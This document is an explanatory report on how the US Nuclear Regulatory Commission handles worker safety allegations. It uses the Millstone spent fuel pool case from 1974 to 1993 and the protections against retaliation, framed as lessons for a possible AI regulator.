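# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Handles Safety Allegations: The Millstone Shutdown and Its Lessons for an AI Regulator

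## The NRC, reactor licenses and the routes open to a worker with a safety concern

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian uses of nuclear material. It licenses the country's commercial power reactors, writes their safety rules, inspects them and penalizes companies that break the rules. It also runs one of the oldest formal systems for receiving and investigating safety concerns from workers in a regulated industry. The system's best-known case involved Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, where an engineer raised a concern about the cooling of spent fuel in 1992. By 1996 the story had been on the cover of a national magazine and all three reactors were shut down. An agency that wanted to hear from insiders at artificial intelligence companies would have to settle questions the NRC has faced for decades, chiefly who judges a report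 and who protects the person who made it.

### What a license binds a company to

The licensee, the company that holds a reactor's license, is responsible for the plant. The NRC does not run reactors or take on that responsibility by licensing them. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, utilities must meet the regulations when they design, build and operate their plants, and the agency uses licensing and inspection to confirm that they do.

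The license incorporates technical specifications, which are operating limits that the company cannot change without a license amendment from the NRC. In licensing, the NRC also relies on a much longer document, the safety analysis report (often called the FSAR, for final safety analysis report), in which the company describes its plant and shows that it is safe. The report covers the equipment, how each piece must perform and the calculations showing that it will do so. It also covers operating procedures, including the operator actions and response times that the calculations assume. The design basis is the set of conditions and limits that engineers designed and analyzed the plant's systems to handle.

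Companies replace pumps and rewrite procedures over a plant's decades of operation, and the NRC would have little time for other work if it had to approve every such change. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) determines which changes need approval. The version in force in July 2026 appears in *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A company may depart from what its safety analysis report describes without NRC approval if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. If the change meets any of the criteria, the company must first obtain a license amendment.

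Four of the criteria cover accidents and equipment malfunctions that the report already analyzes. A change meets one of these if it would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of such an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more cover changes that could cause a type of accident the report does not evaluate, or a malfunction with a result it does not evaluate. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit on a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, and departures from the calculation method used in the company's safety analysis.

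The NRC Office of the Inspector General, in an audit of how the agency oversees 50.59, divided the company's work into an applicability review, screening, evaluation, and documentation and reporting. Engineers first check whether 50.59 or a more specific regulation governs the change, then whether the change affects anything the rule covers, and finally evaluate it against the eight criteria. They must write down why no amendment is necessary. The company keeps that record and, at least every 24 months, sends the NRC a brief description of its changes with a summary of each evaluation.

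Suppose a safety analysis report describes a storage pool whose cooling system can remove the heat from a third of a reactor's fuel, the portion replaced at each refueling. Managers now want to move all the fuel into the pool every time, a full-core offload, because it makes refueling easier. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so the pool would run hotter. The engineers have to ask whether the extra heat increases the likelihood of a cooling equipment failure more than minimally, and whether the existing calculations still cover the case. If no criterion applies, they record their reasons and the company goes ahead, and the NRC may first learn of the change from a summary up to two years later. If one applies, the company has to request a license amendment and wait for approval.

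The weak point of this arrangement is that the company judges its own changes. It writes an evaluation only if somebody at the plant recognizes that a practice is about to depart from the safety analysis report. If the practice departed from the report years ago and nobody thought of it as a change, inspectors have no evaluation to review. The person most likely to notice the discrepancy is an engineer who has reason to read the report closely.

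The rule's eight criteria date from a 1999 amendment. Under the older test that applied during the Millstone events, a change needed prior approval only if it altered the technical specifications or involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999).

In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed giving licensees more flexibility. They could use numerical risk results to show that an increase in the chance of an accident or malfunction is no more than minimal. They could also change calculation methods that now need NRC review, if they adopt an acceptable program to validate their models and quantify the models' uncertainty. The comment period ran to August 31 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The changes were not yet in force in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to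 Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that the NRC had just finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul the agency. That rule dealt with test data from government demonstration reactors.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed staff at power plants. Each plant has at least two of these resident inspectors, who have offices on site and live nearby. They read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check the documents in which the company records problems and fixes. They also receive allegations directly from plant employees. To keep them independent, the NRC limits a posting to seven years and discourages them from going to social events that plant employees attend. The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in late 2022, some of them at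 fuel facilities and construction sites.

Two people cannot watch everything in a large plant, so inspectors sample activities based on potential risk, past experience and regulatory requirements. In 2020, the NRC said that specialists from its regional offices or headquarters carried out another 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant. The companies also send the agency performance indicators every three months.

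Inspectors now check a smaller sample. In March 2026 the commissioners adopted changes to baseline inspections, the minimum that every plant receives. Together with changes from 2025 and security changes still at the proposal stage, these would cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Inspectors had already switched in 2025 to completing the minimum number of samples in each procedure, instead of aiming for a number between the minimum and the maximum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A 175-hour engineering team inspection is moving from once a year to once every three years, according to agency slides titled *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.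 Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors.

The NRC justifies the cut by the industry's improved record since 2000 and by a review that identified several areas where inspectors spent many hours and found very little. That is a fair reason to move hours elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that no mismatches exist outside the sample, since inspectors could not have reported one they never looked at. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur raised a related worry in a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked how the agency would detect unintended effects of its reforms, including "reduced regulatory visibility," and what would lead it to restore a requirement it had dropped.

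With fewer inspection hours, the NRC depends more on what workers report. Its *Backgrounder on Allegations* calls workers' knowledge and experience "the first line of defense against accidents."

### Where a worker can take a concern

The NRC treats as an allegation any claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates, if nobody has yet established whether the claim is true. The threshold is deliberately low, so the person who makes the allegation, called the alleger, does not need to have proof or identify a broken rule. An allegation can concern a potential safety problem, retaliation, or a workplace where people are afraid to speak up.

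The NRC prefers that workers take most concerns to their employer first, because the licensee has primary responsibility for safety and can repair the equipment itself. A worker can tell a supervisor, enter the problem in the plant's corrective action system or use an employee concerns program, which many plants keep outside the normal chain of command. This is usually the quickest way to get a problem fixed, but it leaves the decision with the company whose conduct is in question. A worker who thinks management is wrong gets no independent judgment.

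A worker can take a safety concern to the NRC at any time, without raising it with the employer first, by speaking to a resident inspector or any other NRC staff member, calling a hotline, or writing to the agency. A panel of NRC managers and staff, the Allegation Review Board, then decides on the follow-up, which may be an inspection, an investigation, a request that the licensee examine the matter, a referral to another agency, or no action. The agency aims to resolve simpler technical concerns within six months. It tells the worker what it concluded and, if the concern proves valid, presses the licensee to correct the problem. It normally withholds the worker's name from the public and from NRC staff who don't need to know it.

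The NRC's Office of Investigations looks into suspected willful violations and retaliation by licensees. The agency calls retaliation discrimination, and under the reactor rule, 10 CFR 50.7 (GPO, 2011), it is grounds for a civil penalty or for suspending or revoking the license. The worker cannot remain anonymous in a retaliation investigation, because investigators have to ask the employer about a particular person, and the NRC normally drops the concern if the worker will not be named. Even when investigators substantiate the complaint, the NRC has no authority to restore the worker's job or lost pay. The agency may offer mediation before it investigates, and a settlement reached there is about the only personal remedy its process can lead to. If the two sides settle, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation or penalize the company for it, subject to certain conditions.

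A worker who wants an order of reinstatement has to file separately with the Department of Labor under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) receives these complaints, and its *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* gives the full text of the section. The law protects an employee who, among other things, tells the employer about an alleged violation, refuses to take part in an unlawful practice after identifying the illegality to the employer, or testifies. Congress added the explicit protection for internal complaints only in October 1992, in the same act that extended the time to file from 30 days to 180, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992).

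The test in Section 211 favors the worker. The employee has to show only that the protected act was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other penalty, not that it was the main reason. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If the employee wins, the Secretary of Labor must order reinstatement with back pay and may add compensatory damages, and the employer pays the employee's legal costs on request. A worker who has waited a year without a final decision can usually take the case to a federal district court. In 2019, the U.S. Department of Labor announced an order requiring the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, to reinstate a nuclear employee and pay $123,460 in back wages and interest and $33,835 in damages.

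Congress also separated retaliation complaints from safety decisions. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint about the same matter is pending. It also may not consider a Department of Labor finding that no retaliation took place when it decides whether the hazard exists.

A worker who is willing to ask publicly for NRC action against a plant can file a 2.206 petition. Under 10 CFR 2.206, anyone may ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a license or take other enforcement action. The petition must name the action it seeks and set out the supporting facts, according to eCFR's *§ 2.206 Requests for action under this subpart*. The director of the responsible NRC office then either starts a proceeding or explains in writing why not. The petitioner cannot appeal that decision to the commissioners, though they may review it on their own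 initiative. The agency can also address the problem in a different way than the petitioner asked, as the NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019) explains, and it sends concerns that arrive without a request for enforcement through other channels. Outsiders can read the decision and the reasons for it, but the petitioner has to accept publicity and a decision made by the agency's own management.

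All of these routes depend on the NRC doing its job. A complaint that NRC staff ignored a problem or mismanaged a program goes to the Inspector General, an independent office separate from the similarly named Office of Investigations. The Inspector General investigates the NRC's own employees and contractors and audits its programs. NRC staff who receive a complaint of waste, fraud or abuse by a colleague must refer it to the Inspector General, and the agency does not process it as an allegation. The Inspector General can establish what went wrong and recommend changes, but other bodies are responsible for fixing a plant or restoring a worker's job. NRC management agreed with the recommendations in the Inspector General's 50.59 audit.

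A worker can use several of these routes at once, and one who is fired after raising a safety problem may well need to. The worker has 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, counted from the retaliation or from the day the worker was told of it, whichever came first. This deadline applies regardless of what the NRC is doing.

| Route | Who decides | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
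| Employer's own program | The licensee | A repair or change of practice at the plant |
| Allegation to the NRC | NRC staff, through the Allegation Review Board | An evaluation and a reply; correction of the problem; penalties for the company, including for retaliation; no compensation for the worker |
| 2.206 petition | Director of the responsible NRC office | A public decision with reasons; possibly an order to modify, suspend or revoke a license |
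| Section 211 complaint | Department of Labor, or a federal court if Labor takes more than a year | Reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Complaint about the NRC itself | Inspector General | An investigation or audit of the agency, with findings and recommendations |

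## How the NRC handled workers' allegations before Millstone, 1974 to 1994

Nuclear workers were raising safety problems in public well before the NRC had set procedures for handling them. Karen Silkwood, a technician at a Kerr-McGee fuel plant, took health and safety complaints to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 and died in a car crash a few months later, on her way to meet a reporter. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975. A year later three General Electric engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned over reactor safety, and their disclosures led to congressional hearings. The NRC's procedures for handling allegations date from December 1982.

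### Protection against retaliation, 1977 to 1992

The law on retaliation began with a dispute over whether the NRC could investigate a firing. In 1977 a construction worker at the Callaway plant site said that a contractor had fired him for raising a safety issue with an NRC inspector. The only rule against retaliation then covered complaints about radiation in the workplace, so it did not cover him. NRC staff tried to investigate anyway, under the agency's general powers. Union Electric, the company building the plant, refused to let them in and called the firing a labor matter. An NRC licensing board ordered the construction permits suspended until the company allowed the investigation. An appeal board later agreed that the agency had this power, because a labor dispute could end in a radiation hazard. *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman,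 Greeves and colleagues, 1994), an internal NRC review usually known as NUREG-1499, includes the case in its legal history.

The NRC still could not reinstate a worker, so on November 6, 1978 Congress gave that task to the Department of Labor in Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, renumbered Section 211 in 1992. The NRC added its own rules against discrimination in 1982, mainly because its staff believed they could not fine a company for breaking Section 210 itself.

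The NRC and the Department of Labor could both investigate the same firing. Under working arrangements of May 1983, the NRC would not normally open an investigation while Labor was conducting one, or after Labor had found no violation. Deferring to Labor made some sense because it knew employment disputes, but its investigations took about 80 days on average instead of the 30 allowed by statute, and the appeals that followed could take years. Until 1992 the NRC usually waited for the Secretary of Labor's final decision before penalizing a company. In some cases the five-year limit on civil penalties expired before that decision came.

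A federal appeals court also disagreed with the two agencies about whom Section 210 protected. Charles Atchison, a quality control inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, had reported defects to his employer but not to the government. In 1984 the court ruled that the law did not cover him. In the states under that court, a worker who told the employer first, as the NRC preferred, had no federal protection if the employer then fired him. The 1992 amendment protected workers who reported internally, but only for complaints filed afterwards. Ronald Goldstein, who had used an internal reporting program at the South Texas plant, lost his case in the same court in February 1993.

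Another 1992 change got workers relief sooner, which mattered to anyone without savings. Previously, a worker who won before a Labor Department judge got nothing until the Secretary of Labor had reviewed the case, which took about 15 months on average. Since the amendment, the Secretary has had to order reinstatement and back pay based on the judge's decision, without waiting for that review, though damages have still had to wait for the Secretary's final decision.

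### What a review board did in 1990

In the early 1980s the NRC also created its Office of Investigations. Technical staff still had to resolve the safety concerns and decide which cases to send to the investigators. By 1990 Allegation Review Boards made that decision.

*Office Letter No. 1003, Revision 1* (Murley, 1990) set out how staff in the NRC's headquarters reactor office, which Murley directed, should run an allegations board. The head of the inspection and safeguards division chaired the board, and the other two core members were the office's allegations coordinator and a manager responsible for the reactor in question. The director of the Office of Investigations was invited to every meeting.

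An NRC employee who received an allegation had five workdays to write it down and take it to the coordinator, along with any letter and its envelope. The coordinator decided which office should handle it and told the board's chair, who had ten workdays to convene a meeting. At the meeting, a branch chief proposed a plan and schedule for resolving the allegation. The board judged the allegation's safety significance, gave it a priority from 1 to 4, and approved or changed the plan. It also decided whether to bring in the Office of Investigations and whether to refer the allegation to the licensee, which the NRC now calls a request for information.

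Within ten workdays of the meeting, the branch had to send the alleger a letter explaining how the staff understood the concern, so that the alleger could correct any misunderstanding. Sometimes the staff phoned instead. A worker could wait about five weeks for this first reply even if everyone met their deadlines. Murley set no general time limit for resolving the concern. The board reviewed any allegation still open after 180 days, and every three months after that, to find out what was delaying it. The board did not normally do this for cases that had gone to the Office of Investigations or the Department of Labor.

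At the end, the branch wrote to the alleger to explain what the NRC had done. The board reviewed the closure if it differed substantially from the approved plan. Otherwise, the branch largely judged whether its own work was adequate, and a division director and the coordinator signed off.

On paper, the rules protecting allegers' identities were strict. Staff could not forward an alleger's letter to the company, and they had to lock up documents that named the alleger. But a referral could use wording similar to the allegation's, which may be enough to identify someone when only a few engineers know about a problem. An alleger could ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, but under the guidance letter, staff were not to raise the subject routinely.

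These instructions applied to headquarters. A concern about a particular plant usually went to a board in the NRC's regional office, and Lieberman and colleagues found little written guidance on who should sit on these boards, how deeply they should look or what they should record. The headquarters letter shows how the system was meant to work, but is weaker evidence of how a regional board handled a complaint from Connecticut.

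### The earlier Millstone cases

Paul Blanch supervised instrument engineers at Northeast Utilities, whose subsidiary Northeast Nuclear Energy held the Millstone licenses. In the late 1980s he reported that transmitters made by Rosemount could fail without anyone noticing. Millstone 3 and other plants used them to measure liquid levels for the system that protects the reactor. Lieberman and colleagues later listed the transmitters among the industry-wide safety issues that the NRC had learned of from employees.

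The head of the NRC's regional office asked for an investigation on December 18, 1989. *Request for Investigation* (Russell, 1989) describes an allegation that people at the company had harassed Blanch, with senior managers' knowledge, to restrict the flow of information about the transmitters. It also mentions an allegation that somebody had altered or destroyed safety evaluations. The Office of Investigations worked on the case until August 31, 1992. Such investigations usually took a year, and this one took well over twice that. Meanwhile, Blanch complained to the Department of Labor and reached a settlement, according to the table of contents of a submission by the company's lawyers, Winston & Strawn (1992).

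The NRC proposed fining the company $100,000 anyway. It sent the *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (1993) to Northeast's chief executive on May 4, 1993, more than three years after the request. The notice cited the company for harassing and discriminating against Blanch and for breaking a rule on the timely evaluation and reporting of problems. Blanch told the agency in a letter that Northeast employees regarded the enforcement action as totally ineffective, and in August 1993 he filed a 2.206 petition asking the NRC to reconsider it.

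Time's 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*, reported that two dozen Millstone employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and that the NRC had fined Northeast in two of the cases. The two fines do not show that the other 22 or so claims were true. One of the two cases was Blanch's. The other probably involved an engineer on temporary assignment at Millstone 1 who had written a critical technical evaluation of a cooling system. In an undated news release, the NRC concluded that a manager had retaliated by passing him over for a permanent job, and proposed a $100,000 fine. It proposed another $120,000 fine because the company had taken about five months to correct the technical problem.

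Donald Del Core, an instrument technician, lost his job at Millstone in 1991 and later received a settlement. He told Christianity Today for *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* that he and a colleague had filed about 1,000 complaints with the NRC, some of them about faulty radiation monitors. His count cannot be compared with the NRC's, because the agency often combined related concerns into one allegation. Del Core never worked in the industry again, despite more than 250 applications.

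Lieberman and colleagues had NRC staff count the allegations at every power reactor site from 1990 to 1992, and Millstone had the most.

| Site | All allegations to the NRC | Discrimination allegations to the NRC | Complaints to the Department of Labor | Labor complaints settled or with discrimination found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | 251 | 40 | 18 | 7 |
| Watts Bar | 225 | 85 | 53 | 27 |
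| Palo Verde | 116 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Sequoyah | 87 | 29 | 10 | 4 |
| All sites | 1,997 | 433 | 196 | 76 |

One in eight allegations came from Millstone. This was partly because the site had three reactors, and a few persistent people can also raise a total. Industry lawyers warned the reviewers not to infer a bad safety culture from such numbers. The reviewers agreed that the numbers were ambiguous, since a plant may have few allegations because its workers are afraid to make them. Ambiguous numbers are still a reason to investigate, but the agency's allegation database was not set up to prompt staff to do so. Staff used it to check the status of individual cases, not to identify plants where problems were accumulating.

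The NRC had other signs of trouble. In December 1993 it proposed a $237,500 fine over the company's repeated attempts to repair a small leak in a pipe carrying reactor coolant at Millstone 2. It had also chosen nearby New London for one of four public meetings on retaliation, because workers at plants in the area had complained of discrimination.

According to Time, an engineering director named Mario Bonaca gave Northeast's chief executive an internal report in 1991 that described a "cultural problem" in which staff chronically failed to follow procedures, equipment faults went unresolved, and managers tolerated willful violations. The NRC may not have seen that report. But by the end of 1993 it had a confirmed case of retaliation over a real safety problem at Millstone, and had received more allegations about Millstone than about any other site. Although this evidence didn't show that anything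 was wrong with the spent fuel pool, it was good reason to take the next Millstone engineer seriously. George Galatis, who had raised the pool problem inside the company in 1992, had watched what happened to Blanch.

### The NRC reviews its own program

In July 1993 the Inspector General reported that the NRC's process did not adequately protect workers who alleged retaliation, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. That month the NRC's executive director set up the five-member review team that wrote NUREG-1499. James Lieberman, the director of enforcement, led the team, which included the director of the Office of Investigations. Both men were reviewing the work of their own offices, and Lieberman's office was responsible for handling Blanch's petition for tougher action against Northeast. Their involvement makes the report's criticism of the NRC more persuasive, though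 it may also have narrowed the remedies the team considered. The team's charter required it to stay largely within existing law.

The team wrote to about 300 people, including former allegers, workers who had filed retaliation complaints, and their lawyers. It received more than 60 responses to its call for comments. It also held public meetings in Texas, Arizona, Connecticut and Tennessee, interviewed NRC managers and commissioners, and asked other federal agencies how they handled similar complaints.

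Allegers described the NRC as hard to trust. They said that inspectors questioned their credibility instead of examining the technical problem, that they heard about their cases only sporadically, and that the NRC sometimes closed a case without having understood the concern. Nearly all the people with experience of the system objected to the NRC referring concerns to licensees, which at least one of them called "the wolf guarding the sheep." Licensees wanted every technical concern referred to them so that they could start repairs at once. The NRC's regional offices said they referred between 7 and 15 percent.

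Lieberman and colleagues found no direct evidence that inspectors were neglecting important allegations, and thought the regional offices generally resolved concerns responsibly. They were much more critical of how the program was managed. The allegation manager's post had been vacant for an extended period, and the coordinators had not met for over 18 months. Investigators rarely took up a retaliation case ranked below high priority, so staff sometimes ranked a case high just to get it investigated.

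The team concluded that the NRC "has not taken sufficient steps within its authority" to let workers speak without fear of retaliation. It objected to the word "protection" because the law made retaliation illegal but left workers to pursue their own cases, often against experienced company lawyers. Some had mortgaged their homes to do so. The team recommended a brochure that described the process candidly, though it recognized that fewer workers might then come forward.

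The report made 47 recommendations. For the handling of allegations, the main ones were:

- a full-time senior manager with direct access to the agency's leadership, who would audit the boards' decisions and referrals;
- deadlines for keeping allegers informed, and a form on which they could comment on how the NRC had treated them;
- clearer criteria for referring a concern to the licensee;
- regular training for staff, and toll-free numbers for workers;
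- published allegation counts for each reactor site, and monitoring for sudden increases.

The team wanted the NRC to do about 18 more full investigations of retaliation a year itself, instead of waiting for Labor. It asked for a maximum fine of $500,000 a day, at a time when the maximum for a single act of discrimination was $100,000. It also proposed a "holding period," in which a company would voluntarily maintain the pay and benefits of a worker who alleged retaliation, at least until Labor had investigated. This would have protected the worker from the most immediate danger, the loss of income, but only if the employer accused of retaliating agreed to it.

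The team decided against ending referrals because inspectors could not follow up every concern without more staff, and trying to might delay the important ones. The team also turned down a standing advisory committee of workers and allegers, citing a presidential order to cut the number of such committees. The NRC adopted neither proposal, though the first would have given allegers more independence from the company and the second would have given them a regular voice in the program.

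Some changes began before the report came out. From about October 1993, the Office of Investigations screened every pending retaliation allegation, usually starting by interviewing the alleger. In March 1994, *Response to the Report of the Review Team* (Taylor, 1994) gave the commissioners a plan that answered each recommendation. It is unclear how many of the 47 recommendations were in force by 1995. The NRC did not issue its policy statement on what it expected of licensees until 1996, and the staff had completed 45 of the recommendations by about 1999.

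## The spent fuel pool problem at Millstone 1 and the first response, 1992 to early 1995

George Galatis found the pool problem while ordering a spare part. He had joined Northeast Utilities in June 1982 and later moved to its nuclear group, where he specialized in equipment performance and reliability. In March 1992 he was checking specifications for a heat exchanger that helped cool the spent fuel pool at Millstone 1. He looked in a safety report to find out how much heat the cooling system had to remove. According to Time, he found no heat calculation for what the plant was actually doing.

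At most refuelings, operators moved the reactor's entire core into the pool, and they started sooner than the safety analysis report assumed. The danger depended on how much heat the fuel gave off and what equipment was available to remove it.

### The two cases in the safety analysis report

After operators shut a reactor down, fission stops, but the radioactive fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat drops quickly in the first hours, then more slowly. In the spent fuel pool, water absorbs the heat, and pumps circulate the water through heat exchangers. Fuel moved to the pool sooner gives off more heat, so a calculation of the pool's temperature holds only if the fuel has stayed in the reactor after shutdown for at least as long as the engineers assumed.

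The Millstone 1 report covered two cases, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999). In the normal case, operators moved about a third of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own cooling system removed the heat. In the other case, an "emergency" or "abnormal" offload, they moved the full core after 250 hours, and the reactor's shutdown cooling system helped remove the heat.

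The two cases had to meet different standards. When Northeast applied in 1988 to store more fuel in the pool, it had to show that the water would stay below 150°F, the design limit of the pool's steel liner, after a normal offload, even if a pump failed. For a full-core offload, it could assume that all the equipment worked, and the limit was 212°F, the boiling point. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) gives the results: 140.4°F for a third of the core with a pool pump out of action, and 121.2°F for the full core with one loop of shutdown cooling running. The pool was cooler with the full core because shutdown cooling is far more powerful than the pool's own system. Nobody had to calculate what would happen if shutdown cooling failed with the full core in the pool.

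The looser standard makes sense for something a plant does rarely. At Millstone 1 the "emergency" offload was the usual way to refuel.

### Estimating the heat

A standard approximation, often called the Way-Wigner formula, gives the decay heat P as a fraction of the reactor's power before shutdown, P₀:

P/P₀ = 0.0622 [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran beforehand, both in seconds. At full power, Millstone 1 produced 2,011 megawatts of heat. Suppose it had run for about 18 months, or 47.3 million seconds. At 250 hours (900,000 seconds) after shutdown, the two terms in the brackets are 0.06444 and 0.02906, and the difference is 0.03538. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 0.0022, so the core is still producing 0.22% of its full power, or 4.4 megawatts. A BTU is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by 1°F. One megawatt equals 3.41 million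 BTU per hour, so the core is giving off about 15 million BTU per hour.

Operators also need 58 hours to move all 580 assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) at ten an hour, the rate Northeast assumed in its later calculations. The last column of the table shows the heat when the final assembly reaches the pool. All figures are estimates.

| Wait before the transfer starts | Share of full power | Heat from the core at the start (million BTU/hour) | Heat from the core at the end of the transfer (million BTU/hour) |
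|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 0.22% | 15 | 14 |
| 150 hours | 0.26% | 18 | 16 |
| 100 hours | 0.30% | 21 | 18 |
| 65 hours | 0.34% | 24 | 19 |

The table leaves out the heat from older fuel already in the pool. It also assumes the whole core had run for 18 months, though some of the fuel had been in the reactor longer. Assuming three years instead raises the starting figures by 7 to 11 percent. In 1995, Northeast calculated 22.54 million BTU per hour for a full-core offload after 100 hours, and NRC staff compared this with their own calculations and found it conservative. Northeast's figure included the older fuel, so the formula's 18 to 21 million is about right.

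The 65-hour figure comes from press accounts. The NRC established in its 1999 notice that several transfers began before 150 hours, but it did not give the shortest wait, so the last row is less certain than the others.

Galatis told Time that the plant was putting 23 million BTUs, presumably per hour, into a pool analyzed for 8 million. The formula gives about 6 million for a third of the core after 150 hours, and older fuel would add to that, so his 8 million was probably the normal case and his 23 million a full core moved early. Comparing the two figures is fair if a routine offload has to meet the standard for routine offloads, but it exaggerates how far the plant departed from the full-core case, which the NRC had also accepted. Compared with that case, starting the offload at 150 hours added about a fifth to the heat, and starting at 65 hours added a little over half.

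### Cooling the pool without a procedure

The pool had two heat exchangers of its own, each rated to remove 3.4 million BTU per hour with the water at 125°F. They remove more heat when the water is hotter, so at the 150°F limit they could together remove perhaps 11 million BTU per hour. That would not have been enough to cool a full core after any of the waits in the table, including the approved 250 hours.

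The shutdown cooling system, whose main purpose was to cool the reactor after shutdown, made up the difference. It had two loops, each with a pump and a heat exchanger rated at 22 million BTU per hour. During refueling, operators flooded the space above the open reactor to the level of the pool and removed the gate between them. They then opened valves in the cross-tie, the piping between the shutdown and pool cooling systems, and diverted part of the flow from one shutdown cooling loop to the pool.

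In its 1999 notice, the NRC concluded that the two systems together could always remove the heat, that the pool stayed within its temperature limit, and that the early offloads had no actual safety consequences. It also found that in most of these refuelings the heat exceeded the design capability of the pool's own heat exchangers, so the pool depended on the cross-tie. From 1980 to 1991, operators used the cross-tie without a written procedure.

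Operators needed a procedure because they could set up the connection wrongly. If they left the gate in place, they could overflow the pool or drain the space above the reactor. With the wrong valves open, water could flow from the reactor vessel into the pool. The shutdown cooling piping was also rated for 1,250 pounds per square inch, while the pool's piping was rated for only 200. The procedure that Northeast finally approved in November 1995 kept the connecting valves locked shut in normal operation. It also required operators, before using the connection, to confirm that they had removed the gate.

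Until Northeast added a second connection in 1995, only one of the two shutdown cooling loops could cool the pool this way. If that loop had failed after an early full-core offload, the pool's small heat exchangers would have had to remove the heat until operators restored the loop or found another way to cool the water.

Operators would probably have had time to respond. In the company's worst-case calculation of 1995, the pool took about five hours to boil after losing all cooling, and then lost 57 gallons of water a minute. Operators could have refilled it from the plant's condensate system or its fire-protection system. In November 1995, NRC staff concluded that the pool was unlikely to boil and that its design was safe. They were judging a plant with a second connection and a procedure, which it had lacked during the earlier refuelings. The gap Galatis found in the plant's defenses was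 real, but a failure in those earlier years would likely have led to an overheated pool and a rush to cool it, and a serious accident was much less likely.

### Early offloads from 1974 to 1991

The NRC later identified eleven refuelings between August 31, 1974 and April 7, 1991 in which operators began moving fuel too soon after shutdown. In ten of them (refuelings 2 to 4 and 7 to 13), they began moving the full core after less than 250 hours. In seven of those ten (2 to 4 and 8 to 11), they waited less than 150 hours, the minimum for moving a third of the core. In refueling 5, they moved only part of the core but also began before 150 hours.

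Saving money was one likely reason for the early offloads. Press accounts said they saved about two weeks per refueling, at a time when replacement power cost Northeast $500,000 a day. The shorter wait cannot explain the full two weeks, since starting at 65 hours instead of 250 saves less than eight days. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in UCS's *Fukushima Lessons Learned Tier 3 Items* (2012) that the industry had shortened its refuelings purely for profit. But he was describing a trend since 1990, and Millstone's early offloads began in 1974.

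10 CFR 50.59, the rule on changes to a plant, required Northeast to evaluate the earlier transfers in writing, but Northeast never did. The practice went back to the plant's second refueling, so by the 1980s people at the plant may not have regarded it as a change.

The company had an obvious opportunity to catch the discrepancy in 1988, when it asked to store more fuel. On June 16 it told NRC staff at a meeting that it routinely offloaded the full core. Eight days later, it submitted an application based on the same two cases, with waits of 150 and 250 hours, and did not mention that operators usually started offloading sooner. The NRC found that nobody who prepared or reviewed the application had asked whether those cases matched what the plant did. NRC reviewers approved it in November 1989 after checking the heat from older fuel. They could have found the problem by asking for the dates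 of the last few refuelings.

### Galatis and his managers

In 1992 Galatis first took the problem to George Betancourt, a colleague who had worked on spent fuel for years. Besides the missing calculation, Galatis had noticed that the company had analyzed the loss of a minor cooling system instead of the most important one. He wanted to tell the NRC at once. Betancourt agreed with him about the engineering but warned him, "you do that, and you're dogmeat," according to Time. He promised to back Galatis anyway.

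Galatis then went to the licensing staff, who deal with the NRC on the company's behalf. By his account, they told him they had analyzed the practice, but they could not produce the documents and later denied that the first conversations had taken place. In June 1992 he wrote a memo describing the pool as a license violation and an unreviewed safety question, which would have needed NRC approval. He added that some of the pool's cooling pipes did not meet the requirement to withstand an earthquake.

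According to Time, the company did nothing with the memo for three months. Galatis then filed an internal notice of violation, and Betancourt wrote a memo supporting him. In January 1993 Galatis met with Richard Kacich, the director of nuclear licensing, and asked him to bring in an outside firm, Holtec International, which had done the heat calculations for the 1988 application. Holtec agreed with Galatis that the pool was an unanalyzed safety question, and later warned that the water could reach 216°F if the main cooling system failed.

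In May 1993 Galatis wrote to Eric DeBarba, the vice president of nuclear engineering, and threatened to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force on what people at the company called "George's issues." By October, Galatis was writing to John Opeka, who ran the nuclear group, and Bernard Fox, the company's president. He mentioned the criminal penalties for intentional misconduct in dealings with the NRC. Opeka objected to his tone but hired a second firm, which also agreed with Galatis.

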